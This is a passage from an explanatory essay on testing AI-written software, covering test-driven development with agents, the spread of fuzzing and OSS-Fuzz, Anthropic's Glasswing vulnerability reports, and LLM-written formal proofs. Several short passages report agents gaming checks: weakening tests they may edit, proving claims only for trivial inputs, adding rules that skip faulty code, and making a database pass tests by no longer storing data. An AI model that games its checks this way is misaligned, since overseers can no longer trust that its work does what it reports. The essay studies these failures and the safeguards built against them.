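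*TDD-Agent* (2026) reports more favorable results from a system built around TDD, in which the model wrote tests, then code, and then revised both based on the test results. Writing tests first without revising afterwards raised the share of programs that passed by only a limited amount compared with writing code directly. The full system did best, and also outperformed a version that could revise the code but not the tests.

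That last result conflicts with the usual view of TDD, in which the test is a fixed standard that the code has to meet. When an agent writes the test, the test may be wrong, so letting the agent correct it can help. But an agent that can change the test can also weaken it until faulty code passes.

Wrong test results can do more harm than no tests. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) describes a system in which one AI agent develops a web application and another tests it and reports back. When both agents ran on Qwen3.5, a fairly weak model, the test reports were often wrong or repetitive. The developing agent made unnecessary repairs, tests that had worked began alternating between passing and failing, and the system ran out of its allotted test feedback before it reached the real defects.

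In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 studies and related records but declined to combine the results into one overall effect of TDD, partly because experiments often give the model tests that somebody else wrote. Such tests add information about what the program should do, so an improvement may come from that information rather than from writing tests before code. Liang and colleagues also warn that telling an agent to use TDD doesn't prove that it did.

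Unlike a human developer, an agent runs inside software that can log every edit and test run, so a team could check whether a test failed before the agent wrote the code. The software could even block changes to the main program until a test had failed. Such a rule would need care, because a test can fail for the wrong reason. If the agent misspelled `apply_discount` in its test, the test would fail without showing anything about SAVE200. Still, the rule would let teams enforce the order of work, which they could never do with human developers.

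It's less clear that developers should ask an agent for the test first, since the order seems to matter little when people write the code. A stronger reason to do so is that a developer can read the test before any code exists. The line that expects a price of 0 for SAVE200 shows that the order would be free. A developer who wanted the shop to reject the discount code could say so before the agent writes the function.

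Some systems already prompt users to accept, reject or correct examples of this kind. But Liang and colleagues point out that some experiments replace the user with a finished program that always gives the right answer. Real users may be unsure what the answer should be, or may not want to take the time to work it out.

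## Setup effort and shared services: how fuzzing spread, and where it stopped

Unlike test-driven development, fuzzing demands its effort up front. Somebody has to set up a fuzzer before it finds anything, but once it is running, nobody has to remember to use it. Since 1990, researchers and large companies have removed much of that setup work, and Google now continuously fuzzes about a thousand widely used open-source projects. Teams that write ordinary business software don't seem to have adopted fuzzing.

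### The loop and the harness

Most fuzzers today are coverage-guided, which means that they track which parts of a program each input causes to run. They repeat four steps:

1. Pick an input from a saved collection, such as a valid image file.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a piece.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the program crashes, report the input. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.

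Keeping these inputs lets the fuzzer build on partial success. Suppose a program checks that a file starts with the letters SAVE, comparing one letter at a time. Four random bytes have a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that starts with S because it reaches the second comparison. It then changes copies of that file until one starts with SA, and so on. If each try changes one of the four bytes in the best file so far, the fuzzer needs about 4,000 tries on average to pass the check.

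A fuzzer produces raw data, which most functions can't use directly. The developer therefore writes a harness, a small program that turns the data into suitable inputs and passes them to the code under test. With Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, a harness for the shop's original discount function could look like this:

```python
def test_one_input(data):
    source = atheris.FuzzedDataProvider(data)
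    total = source.ConsumeIntInRange(0, 1_000_000)
    code = source.ConsumeUnicodeNoSurrogates(12)
    apply_discount(total, code)
```

The harness contains no expected price. A crash is the oracle, and it needs no specification because hardly any program is supposed to crash.

But the developer does need to know how the shop uses the function. This fuzzer would soon report that the function crashes on a mistyped code. If the checkout page passes on whatever the customer typed, the bug is real. If the page rejects badly formed codes first, no customer can cause the crash, and the fault is in the harness.

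### From a class project to a shared service

Fuzzing began as a student project. It was the first item on a list of assignments, still hosted by the University of Wisconsin, that Barton Miller gave an operating systems class in the fall of 1988. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990) reported crashing 25% to 33% of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tried. About 15 years later, Miller, Cooksey and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, still used unstructured random input and counted only a crash or a hang as a failure, so testers didn't have to work out the correct output for any input.

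Random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a structured file. Before 2013, the alternative was to write a separate fuzzer for each file format, so the choices were "either not very good or a lot of work" (Böck, 2017, *Fuzzing*).

Microsoft's SAGE tool calculated which inputs would send a program down a new path. SAGE's developers credited it with about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing exposed during the development of Windows 7. It ran around the clock on a large group of machines, and few other companies had the computers or specialists for that.

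Michał Zalewski's fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released in 2013, made the coverage-guided loop easy to use. It needed no description of the file format because it learned from the paths each input took through the code. Böck, in *Fix all the bugs*, gives the procedure in two steps: compile the program with AFL's version of the compiler, then start the fuzzer with a sample file. *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* (2022) attributes AFL's success partly to researchers' ability to run it on many programs without preparation.

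The two steps were enough for programs that read files, but not for much other code. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, contained a flaw called Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords. The server did not crash, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes would have missed the flaw.

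A year later, *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) described finding the flaw again with AFL and AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops a program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. Böck wrote a small harness that read OpenSSL's opening messages from a file, and the fuzzer needed about six hours. Kostya Serebryany of Google did it in five minutes with libFuzzer, which calls a function directly instead of starting a whole program for each input. Wheeler (2015) concluded that anyone writing in C or C++ should seriously consider combining fuzzing with AddressSanitizer.

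Böck knew there was a bug to find, but his experiment still suggests that computing power was not the obstacle. On a security mailing list, Zalewski (2015) wondered why nobody had used AFL to find Heartbleed first: "Was it too counterintuitive to set this up?" Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, replied that Böck's harness was clever but took some effort, and that the technique would not extend far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols.

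Google took over more of the work with OSS-Fuzz, a free service for open-source projects launched on December 1, 2016. According to *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), Google supplies the machines, the fuzzers and tools such as AddressSanitizer, notifies a project's maintainers of each bug, and confirms that their fix works. In one early case, a developer introduced a memory error into FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found the error a few hours later, and the maintainer fixed it the same day.

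Maintainers still had to write the harnesses and fix the bugs. Within five months, Google acknowledged in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that this was "often a significant amount of work" for people who might be volunteers, and offered to pay them. A project could earn $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 in total, including up to $5,000 for efficient harnesses that ran more than 80% of the code and up to $5,000 for keeping the harnesses up to date and using them in regular testing. *A New Chapter for OSS-Fuzz* (Ruhstaller and Chang, 2018) said that Google might also provide a sample harness, often generated by a tool.

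By 2023, Google had paid over $600,000 to more than 65 contributors, an average of roughly $9,000 each. That year it raised the maximum reward per project to $30,000, according to *Taking the next step* (2023). The *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* also offer up to $1,000 for each 10% increase in the share of a project's code that fuzzing reaches. Google's early announcements and current *OSS-Fuzz* page show that the service has grown steadily.

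| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 found | 264 potential |
| February 2023 | 850 | 28,000 fixed | over 8,800 fixed |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 fixed | over 13,000 fixed |

The programming language Go removed another step in March 2022, when version 1.18 added fuzzing to its standard test command. A Go developer can write a harness next to the unit tests without installing anything. When the fuzzer finds a failing input, Go saves it, and the ordinary tests rerun it from then on. The developer still has to write the harness and start the search.

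### Why ordinary teams hold back

Between February 2023 and May 2025, the number of projects in OSS-Fuzz rose by about 18%, while the number of fixed bugs rose by about 79%, so most of the growth in fixed bugs probably came from projects already in the service. Part of the reason is that Google only accepts projects with many users or an important role in the internet's infrastructure. Companies with private code have to run their own copy of OSS-Fuzz. Nobody has reliably counted how many do, but an ordinary application team has less to gain from fuzzing than OpenSSL does.

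Wheeler's advice was aimed mainly at C and C++, where a crash often means an attacker could read or overwrite memory. Python and Java normally prevent this, so a crash in the shop's discount function produces an error page. In the cost inequality, the loss `L` is therefore smaller, and so is `d`, the chance of catching a defect, because most mistakes in business software give a wrong answer without crashing. Fuzzers can find wrong answers, as OSS-Fuzz did with an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, but only when the harness includes a way to recognize them.

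Lack of skill is a barrier to fuzzing even where the stakes are high. *Human Side of Smart Contract Fuzzing* (2025) studied developers of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. These developers either knew nothing about fuzzing or thought of it as adding randomness to unit tests, and they struggled to run the fuzzer because it lacked suitable documentation and examples. Fuzzing specialists wrote better harnesses but were more frustrated by how little the tool automated.

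However, the developers were better than the specialists at writing invariants (rules that must always hold) because they understood the contracts' financial logic. A team that wants to find more than crashes therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, and a small team may have neither a fuzzing specialist nor time to train one.

Harnesses also need upkeep. If the shop changed `apply_discount` to require a customer's name, the old harness would fail on every input until somebody updated it. A harness can also keep running but miss all the code added since it was written, so that finding no bugs looks like evidence that the new code works.

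### Replacing the crash with a rule

Property-based testing can catch wrong answers that never crash a program, such as the negative price for SAVE200. It is also easier to fit into daily work than fuzzing, which may take hours. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which usually takes seconds, so developers can run the test with their unit tests on every change.

The idea has been available since 2000, when Koen Claessen and John Hughes published QuickCheck for Haskell. Developers have since copied it into most popular languages, but it has spread mainly among enthusiasts and in companies with unusually complex code. Harrison Goldstein and colleagues interviewed 30 experienced users at Jane Street, a trading firm that relies heavily on the method. They valued it most for testing complex code and for giving them more confidence than ordinary tests. They struggled to write the rules and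 the code that generates suitable inputs, and to tell how thorough the tests were.

Jane Street's developers had support from colleagues and had already decided the method was worthwhile, so the obstacles are probably greater elsewhere. A shared service can't remove them as easily as it did for fuzzing. Google can recognize a crash in FreeType without knowing much about fonts, but it can't know whether a shop lets customers combine two discount codes.

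### Harnesses and rules written by AI

Language models can read a library's documentation and write the few lines that call it, so they can produce harnesses with little effort. Google used one to write more harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, and these helped find 26 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One had been in OpenSSL for two decades, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing that library since at least 2017. The existing harnesses had presumably never run the faulty code in a way that triggered the flaw.

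The problem with AI-written harnesses is false crashes. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a tool called HarnessAgent, which found 15 real bugs but also 43 false ones. Many of the false crashes happened because the harness called a library's internal functions in ways the library's own code never would, either in the wrong order or with invalid values, such as an incorrect size for a block of memory.

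Later tools filter the crashes better. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent investigates each crash and decides whether the library or the harness is at fault. About 20% of the crashes the system reported were false, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three earlier AI tools. In 12 of the 20 mistakes the researchers studied, the agent had not found the library's rule for using the function correctly. In the other eight, it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. A newer model, GLM-5.2, judged 14 of the 20 correctly, so the rate of false reports should continue to fall.

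Results can be better in Java, where programs usually signal errors in a more orderly way than in C. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports that AI-written harnesses caused 14 crashes in 12 hours, all of them real bugs. The crashes came from only two libraries, too few to establish a typical rate.

Agents can also write harnesses for code that other agents wrote. *SAFuzz* (2026) tested this on 288 programming problems and found that the time required grew in proportion to the number of problems.

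AI therefore reduces the setup cost `S` in the cost inequality but may increase the number of false alarms, `a`, which maintainers are already tired of. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes an offer to work with the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects on AI-written harnesses and bug reports. Fifty-eight percent never replied, and the replies ranged from interest to refusal. The maintainers' main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports of bugs that turned out to be in the harness. Coverity's customers stopped trusting its warnings for a similar reason.

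Models can also write the rules for property-based tests. In 2025, Muhammad Maaz and colleagues had an agent study 100 popular Python packages, infer rules from the code and documentation, and test them with Hypothesis. The researchers reviewed a sample of its bug reports and judged 56% valid, but only 32% worth sending to the maintainers. Many of the valid reports, like many FindBugs warnings at Google, were not important enough to act on. An agent can't infer a rule that nobody has written down, such as that SAVE10 means ten percent.

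### More flaws found than fixed

Maintainers can now receive bug reports without writing a harness. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, launched Project Glasswing to find security flaws with its strongest model at the time, Mythos Preview. By May, it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026), about as many as OSS-Fuzz had enrolled in eight years. The model can report a crash, as a fuzzer does, or only a suspected flaw.

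Repairs have not kept up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's public figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

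Between the two dates, the share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled because maintainers received about 3,500 new reports and patched about 530 flaws.

The security firm VulnCheck has been more critical. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total of suspected flaws grew by nearly 12,000 between September and November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

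Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why 217 and 629 can both be correct. VulnCheck's 217 counts entries whose status is "fixed", whereas Anthropic's 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be harsh, and many of the reports were too recent to expect a patch. But by either count, more than 4,000 reported flaws have no recorded fix.

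Some of those reports are wrong. Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 suspected flaws they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms also reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 suspected flaws. In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic describes its human capacity to check the findings as the bottleneck.

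Anthropic has therefore sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws (63%) straight to maintainers, and it warns that these reports may include false alarms. Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. The service borrows its entry criteria from OSS-Fuzz, but Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) also says that it is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

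When VulnCheck looked, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had published 34 of the reports they received from Anthropic. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The maintainers, not Anthropic, check the reports, and one that turns out to be wrong can take them hours.

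Carefully checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-based scanner and verifies each finding before reporting it, with evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. By Cornelißen's own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, which came from only 15 projects. Checking 38,000 findings as carefully would take a lot of work.

Ownership probably matters too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes repairs to Anthropic's own systems, where the company can assign paid staff without having to persuade an outside maintainer. Volunteer maintainers may soon have less time to fix bugs. OSS-Fuzz gives maintainers 90 days before it makes a new bug public, but Anthropic plans a 30-day period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027.

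## The need for a specification: formal verification before and after AI

Unlike fuzzing, formal verification needs a specification, an exact description of correct behavior. Until recently it also needed a proof that only a specialist could write. Agents now write many such proofs for a dollar or two, so the specification has become the harder part.

### Code, specification and proof

A verifier takes in code, a specification and a proof, and either accepts or rejects them. If it accepts, the code meets the specification for every input that the specification covers.

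Much of the work goes into loops, because a loop can run any number of times. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, use the example of a loop that adds up the whole numbers from `n` down to 1:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total, left = 0, n
    while left > 0:
        total = total + left
        left = left - 1
    return total
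```

The specification is that for any `n` of zero or more, the result equals `n × (n + 1) / 2`. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass:

```
total + left × (left + 1) / 2  =  n × (n + 1) / 2
```

1. Before the first pass, `total` is 0 and `left` is `n`, so the two sides are equal.
2. Each pass adds `left` to `total` and then lowers `left` by one. The left side becomes `(total + left) + (left - 1) × left / 2`, which simplifies to what it was before the pass.
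3. The loop stops when `left` is 0. The second term is then 0, so `total` equals `n × (n + 1) / 2`.

Dafny proves simple steps with an automatic solver, but the programmer often has to supply the invariants. In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, the programmer writes out more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes invariants and other hints as a barrier, because they require knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed.

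A correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a sorting function whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. In Dafny, it might look like this:

```
method Sort(items: seq<int>) returns (sorted: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |sorted| ==> sorted[i] <= sorted[j]
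{
  sorted := [];
}
```

This function ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no items out of order. The specification needs a second condition:

```
  ensures multiset(sorted) == multiset(items)
```

A multiset records how many times each item appears, so the output must now contain the same items as the input, duplicates included. With this line, Dafny would reject the empty list.

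*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification sound if every result it allows is one the user wants, and complete if it allows every result the user wants. The first sorting specification is complete but unsound. A specification that required each item to be larger than the one before would be incomplete, because it would rule out the correct answer for a list with two 3s. No tool can fully check either property, since only the user knows which results they want.

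### What proofs used to cost

The best-known example of how much work formal verification took before AI is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving them correct took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann calculates that this is 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. At that rate and $100 an hour, verifying a ten-line change would cost about $4,000. In the invented example, defects cost the company an average of $100 a change.

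CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six person-years, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to do such work.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from AI-assisted attacks, estimates from limited data that the effort of verifying a program grows with the square of its length. At that rate, a program ten times as long as seL4 would take about 2,000 person-years to verify. Linux, with about 40 million lines, would take more than 100 million person-years, even if seL4 had taken only eight.

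### Where verification paid anyway

Cryptographic code suits formal verification unusually well because it is short, a published standard usually defines the right output, and one mistake can expose millions of people. The Firefox browser adopted code from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, although the style of the generated code made adoption harder. Formal verification also helped find an attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The attack would have let someone impersonate a user's computer.

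Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is "perhaps the world's largest user of automated reasoning", according to a talk by Amazon's Michael Whalen summarized in *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues. Its engineers sometimes verified a system's design rather than the finished code, and found that this forced them to think more clearly and gave them the confidence to make the code faster. AWS runs the services it verifies, so it probably bears a larger share of the loss from a defect than most software makers do.

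Verified code does not always get widely used. Researchers developed miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, over ten years, but far more programs use OpenSSL, partly because developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* reports that technology companies seldom use verification in development, and names only AWS and MongoDB, a database company, as exceptions. Even at these two companies, researchers usually provide verification as a special service.

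### Kleppmann's prediction

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. The argument has three steps:

1. Proofs will become cheap. Language models were already good at writing them with an expert's guidance, and Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years.
2. A proof spares people from reading the code. If an agent can prove that its code is correct, nobody needs to review it, just as nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces.
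3. The proof checker rejects invented proofs. A model that makes up a false step has to try again, so its tendency to produce convincing nonsense does little harm.

Kleppmann acknowledged that the difficulty would move to the specification, which still takes expertise to read and write. But writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and AI could help translate between English and formal language. Kleppmann expected culture change to soon be the limiting factor.

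### Proofs got cheap within a year

The first step has largely come true. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single-model score on DafnyBench, a benchmark in which models restore missing hints in Dafny programs, rose from about 68% to about 89%. Counting a problem as solved if any of the tested models solved it gives about 96%.

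VeriContest, a harder benchmark published in May 2026, covers competitive-programming problems in Rust and scores each stage separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had one attempt at each problem, achieved the best results in the benchmark's first evaluation.

| Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 92.2% |
| Write the specification | 48.3% |
| Prove that given code meets a given specification | 14.0% |
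| All three, from an English description | 5.3% |

Five months later, agents had verified the code for every problem. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for all 1,007 problems. The agents proved the resulting 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a second run, a cheaper model tried each theorem first, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

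The two results are not directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues let the agents revise each proof up to 40 times after the checker rejected it. They also ran the original task with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. The model proved 18 on its first attempt and 49 within ten. The checker's feedback therefore accounts for much of the improvement, which is consistent with Kleppmann's third step. Some of the rest may come from memorization, since the benchmark's proofs had been public since May. Memorization is less of a concern in the Lean run, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

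The firm behind the study, Asymptotic, makes the verifier it tested. Competition problems are also short and come with an exact description. Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues in *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* that benchmarks need to cover the messier parts of real work, such as changing programs, ambiguous specifications and code that does several things at once.

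In a larger example, de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and then proved the new code correct. De Moura, who created Lean and works at AWS, adds that nobody expected this to be possible yet.

In mathematics, agents write proofs far longer than seL4's. Anthropic used AI to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The blogger's computer ran out of memory checking the proof, so Anthropic lent them one with 96 processor cores. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

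### Who uses proofs on real code

The largest effort so far is Anthropic's. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes its work with Theorem, a formal methods firm, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All 123 came from OSS-Fuzz, a fuzz-testing service, but Claude still found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length, which is about 900 times that of seL4's proof. However, Anthropic's proofs cover only security properties, while seL4's covers what the kernel does.

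Companies have also begun to use proofs on their own new code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to describe the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in formal terms, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the formal verification company Runtime Verification, call the result good news but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. Since June 2026, Asymptotic has used its verifier on Rust packages for the Solana blockchain.

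These are AI companies or verification specialists, so they are weak evidence about ordinary software teams. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists AWS, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users and counts more than 9,000 GitHub projects that depend on Lean, though some of these are mathematics projects.

### Proving the wrong thing

The first objection to Kleppmann's prediction is that most software has no settled specification. The online shop, for example, may have no rule on whether customers can combine two discount codes until one tries to. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe, researchers also could not agree on what a specification is. Some meant a precise statement of expected behavior, and others counted almost any document about a program, including its code.

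Agents can fill this gap with documents that only look like specifications. One seminar speaker, from the aerospace company Lockheed, had asked people and agents to design search-and-rescue drones. The agents' documents, which the speaker called "specifictions", were well formed but often settled details too early or changed the meaning of terms along the way.

A program can even pass verification with almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny code and translates it into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier checked that the code would finish and was well formed, but not that it gave the right answer. The system's instructions are a plausible cause, because their worked example also had no postcondition,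 but the study did not separate their effect from the limits of the model.

To prevent this, Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejects a proof unless the postcondition refers to a separately written specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified solutions on one Rust benchmark and 15% on VeriContest failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from errors in translation or in the tests, but incomplete specifications are a likely cause.

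A specification can also define the correct answer without limiting running time or memory. In *AxDafny* (2026), an agent wrote solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems and proved them correct. Only six passed the original tests, because 44 were too slow and two used too much memory.

The risk is greater when the model sees faulty code first. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models an English requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. With GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 126 of 500 correct programs and 33 of 903 faulty ones. In 27 of those 33, the model's specification matched the bug. In the shop example, the model would read code that takes ten dollars off and then write a specification that requires ten dollars off, although the request was for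 ten percent.

If half of all programs were faulty, these rates would mean that about one in eight verified programs was wrong. The models also captured the requirement correctly for only about a quarter of the faulty programs, although Wang and colleagues could not classify many of the more complicated specifications. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so a current model that uses it should do better.

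People make mistakes in specifications too. The essay on cyber resilience cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an AWS encryption library.

#### Ways to catch a bad specification

Some mistakes in a specification are discovered because the proof fails. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A Lean version that doesn't exclude zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and cannot be proved. Xena uses this example to show that a Lean statement needs checking before the proof does. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without exposing the mistake.

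Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In Axiom's proof, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. For about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

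Models can help people read specifications. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, has one model describe a specification in plain English without seeing the original request. A second model then compares this description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front item from a list, but the first model described the specification as keeping everything except the last item. This mismatch is easier to see in English than in the formula `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`.

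Amster and colleagues scored the tool by averaging the rates at which it accepted good specifications and flagged bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80% to 84% when it judged the request and the specification side by side, and 88% to 93% with the two-step method. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% in a single step. These are good results, but the specifications were short, and many of the errors were obvious, such as a statement turned into its opposite.

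A specification can also be useful without being complete. Memory errors account for about 70% of security vulnerabilities, and the same rule against them applies to every program. Other rules are short even when the code is complicated. For a compression library, the most important one is that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. Zhai and colleagues proved that six operations on Optimism, a blockchain network, cannot run while the system is paused. Proofs of such rules do not show that a program does everything its users want, but each excludes a serious kind of failure.

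### What a proof takes for granted

The second objection is that a proof covers a description of the program, but the program runs inside a larger system. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs depend on to run, which the proof did not cover.

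People also have to trust the checker. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. More often, an agent gets around the rules without breaking the checker. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, some agents proved a claim about an addition loop only for inputs of zero or less. The researchers also built an example in which an added rule skipped the faulty code and simply declared the required result.

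Kleppmann's third step therefore holds only if the agent cannot change what it has to prove. Serbanuta and colleagues enforced this by rejecting any proof whose theorem differed from the original by even a single character or that added new assumptions. Where agents write their own specifications, a separate audit can help. Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 defective programs with valid proofs and 12 sound ones, and an AI auditor classified all 24 correctly. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

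Supporters reply that a proof still leaves much less to trust. Developers must still trust the specification, the checker and the machine, but no longer every line of the code. They can then focus fuzzing on the unverified parts, as happened with zlib.

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* argues that these unverified connections are now the main bottleneck. AI makes proofs abundant, but proofs written with different tools are rarely compatible. Researchers have produced dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C alone. If a shop verified its discount function in Dafny and its payment service in another system, it could not easily combine the two proofs into one about the amount a customer pays. Galois calls this "Formal Babel" and proposes one shared formal description of each major language, compilers that come with proofs of their own correctness, and common foundations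 for the proof tools.

The VeriContest results support Galois's view on a small scale. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, the researchers had to rewrite code or part of a specification before they could translate it into Lean. Their tools could not handle text characters, fractional numbers and other features that are common in business software. Programs that do several things at once are even harder to verify, and the version of seL4 for several processor cores remains unverified.

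Anthropic's method avoids one of the gaps, because a proof about compiled code does not depend on the compiler being correct. But Galois, which has an interest in better verification infrastructure, probably overstates its case when it calls infrastructure the last bottleneck, because connected proofs would still need correct specifications. Whalen described a related problem at AWS, which has expert staff and years of experience. The "grand challenge" there is to write specifications that span several services and prove something a customer cares about.

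### When the requirements change

The third objection is that verified programs are hard to maintain, because every new feature needs its own proof and may break old ones. De Moura's earlier work at Microsoft used an automatic solver to find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs were so brittle that small edits to the code could break them.

Proofs that are easy to produce are useful when the code changes but its purpose does not. If a developer wants a faster compression library, decompression must still return the original file, and an agent can keep rewriting the code until the proof succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, argues that proofs could speed up agents' work for this reason. Lorica had earlier described an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The changed database passed every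 test, but it would have been impossible to prove that it returned whatever a user saved.

The reply is weaker when the program's purpose changes. If the shop decides to let customers combine two codes, somebody has to change the specification before an agent can redo the proof. In a business where the rules change every month, updating the specification could be most of the work. DafnyBench and VeriContest don't measure that work, because each problem requires one proof about a fixed program.

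### Which bugs are worth a proof

The last objection is that most bugs are cheap enough to fix after they appear. In the invented example, 2% of changes contain a defect and the team bears 20% of each $5,000 loss, so defects cost it an average of $20 a change. At the VeriContest price of $1.20 each, proofs would pay for themselves if they caught 6% of the defects that would otherwise ship.

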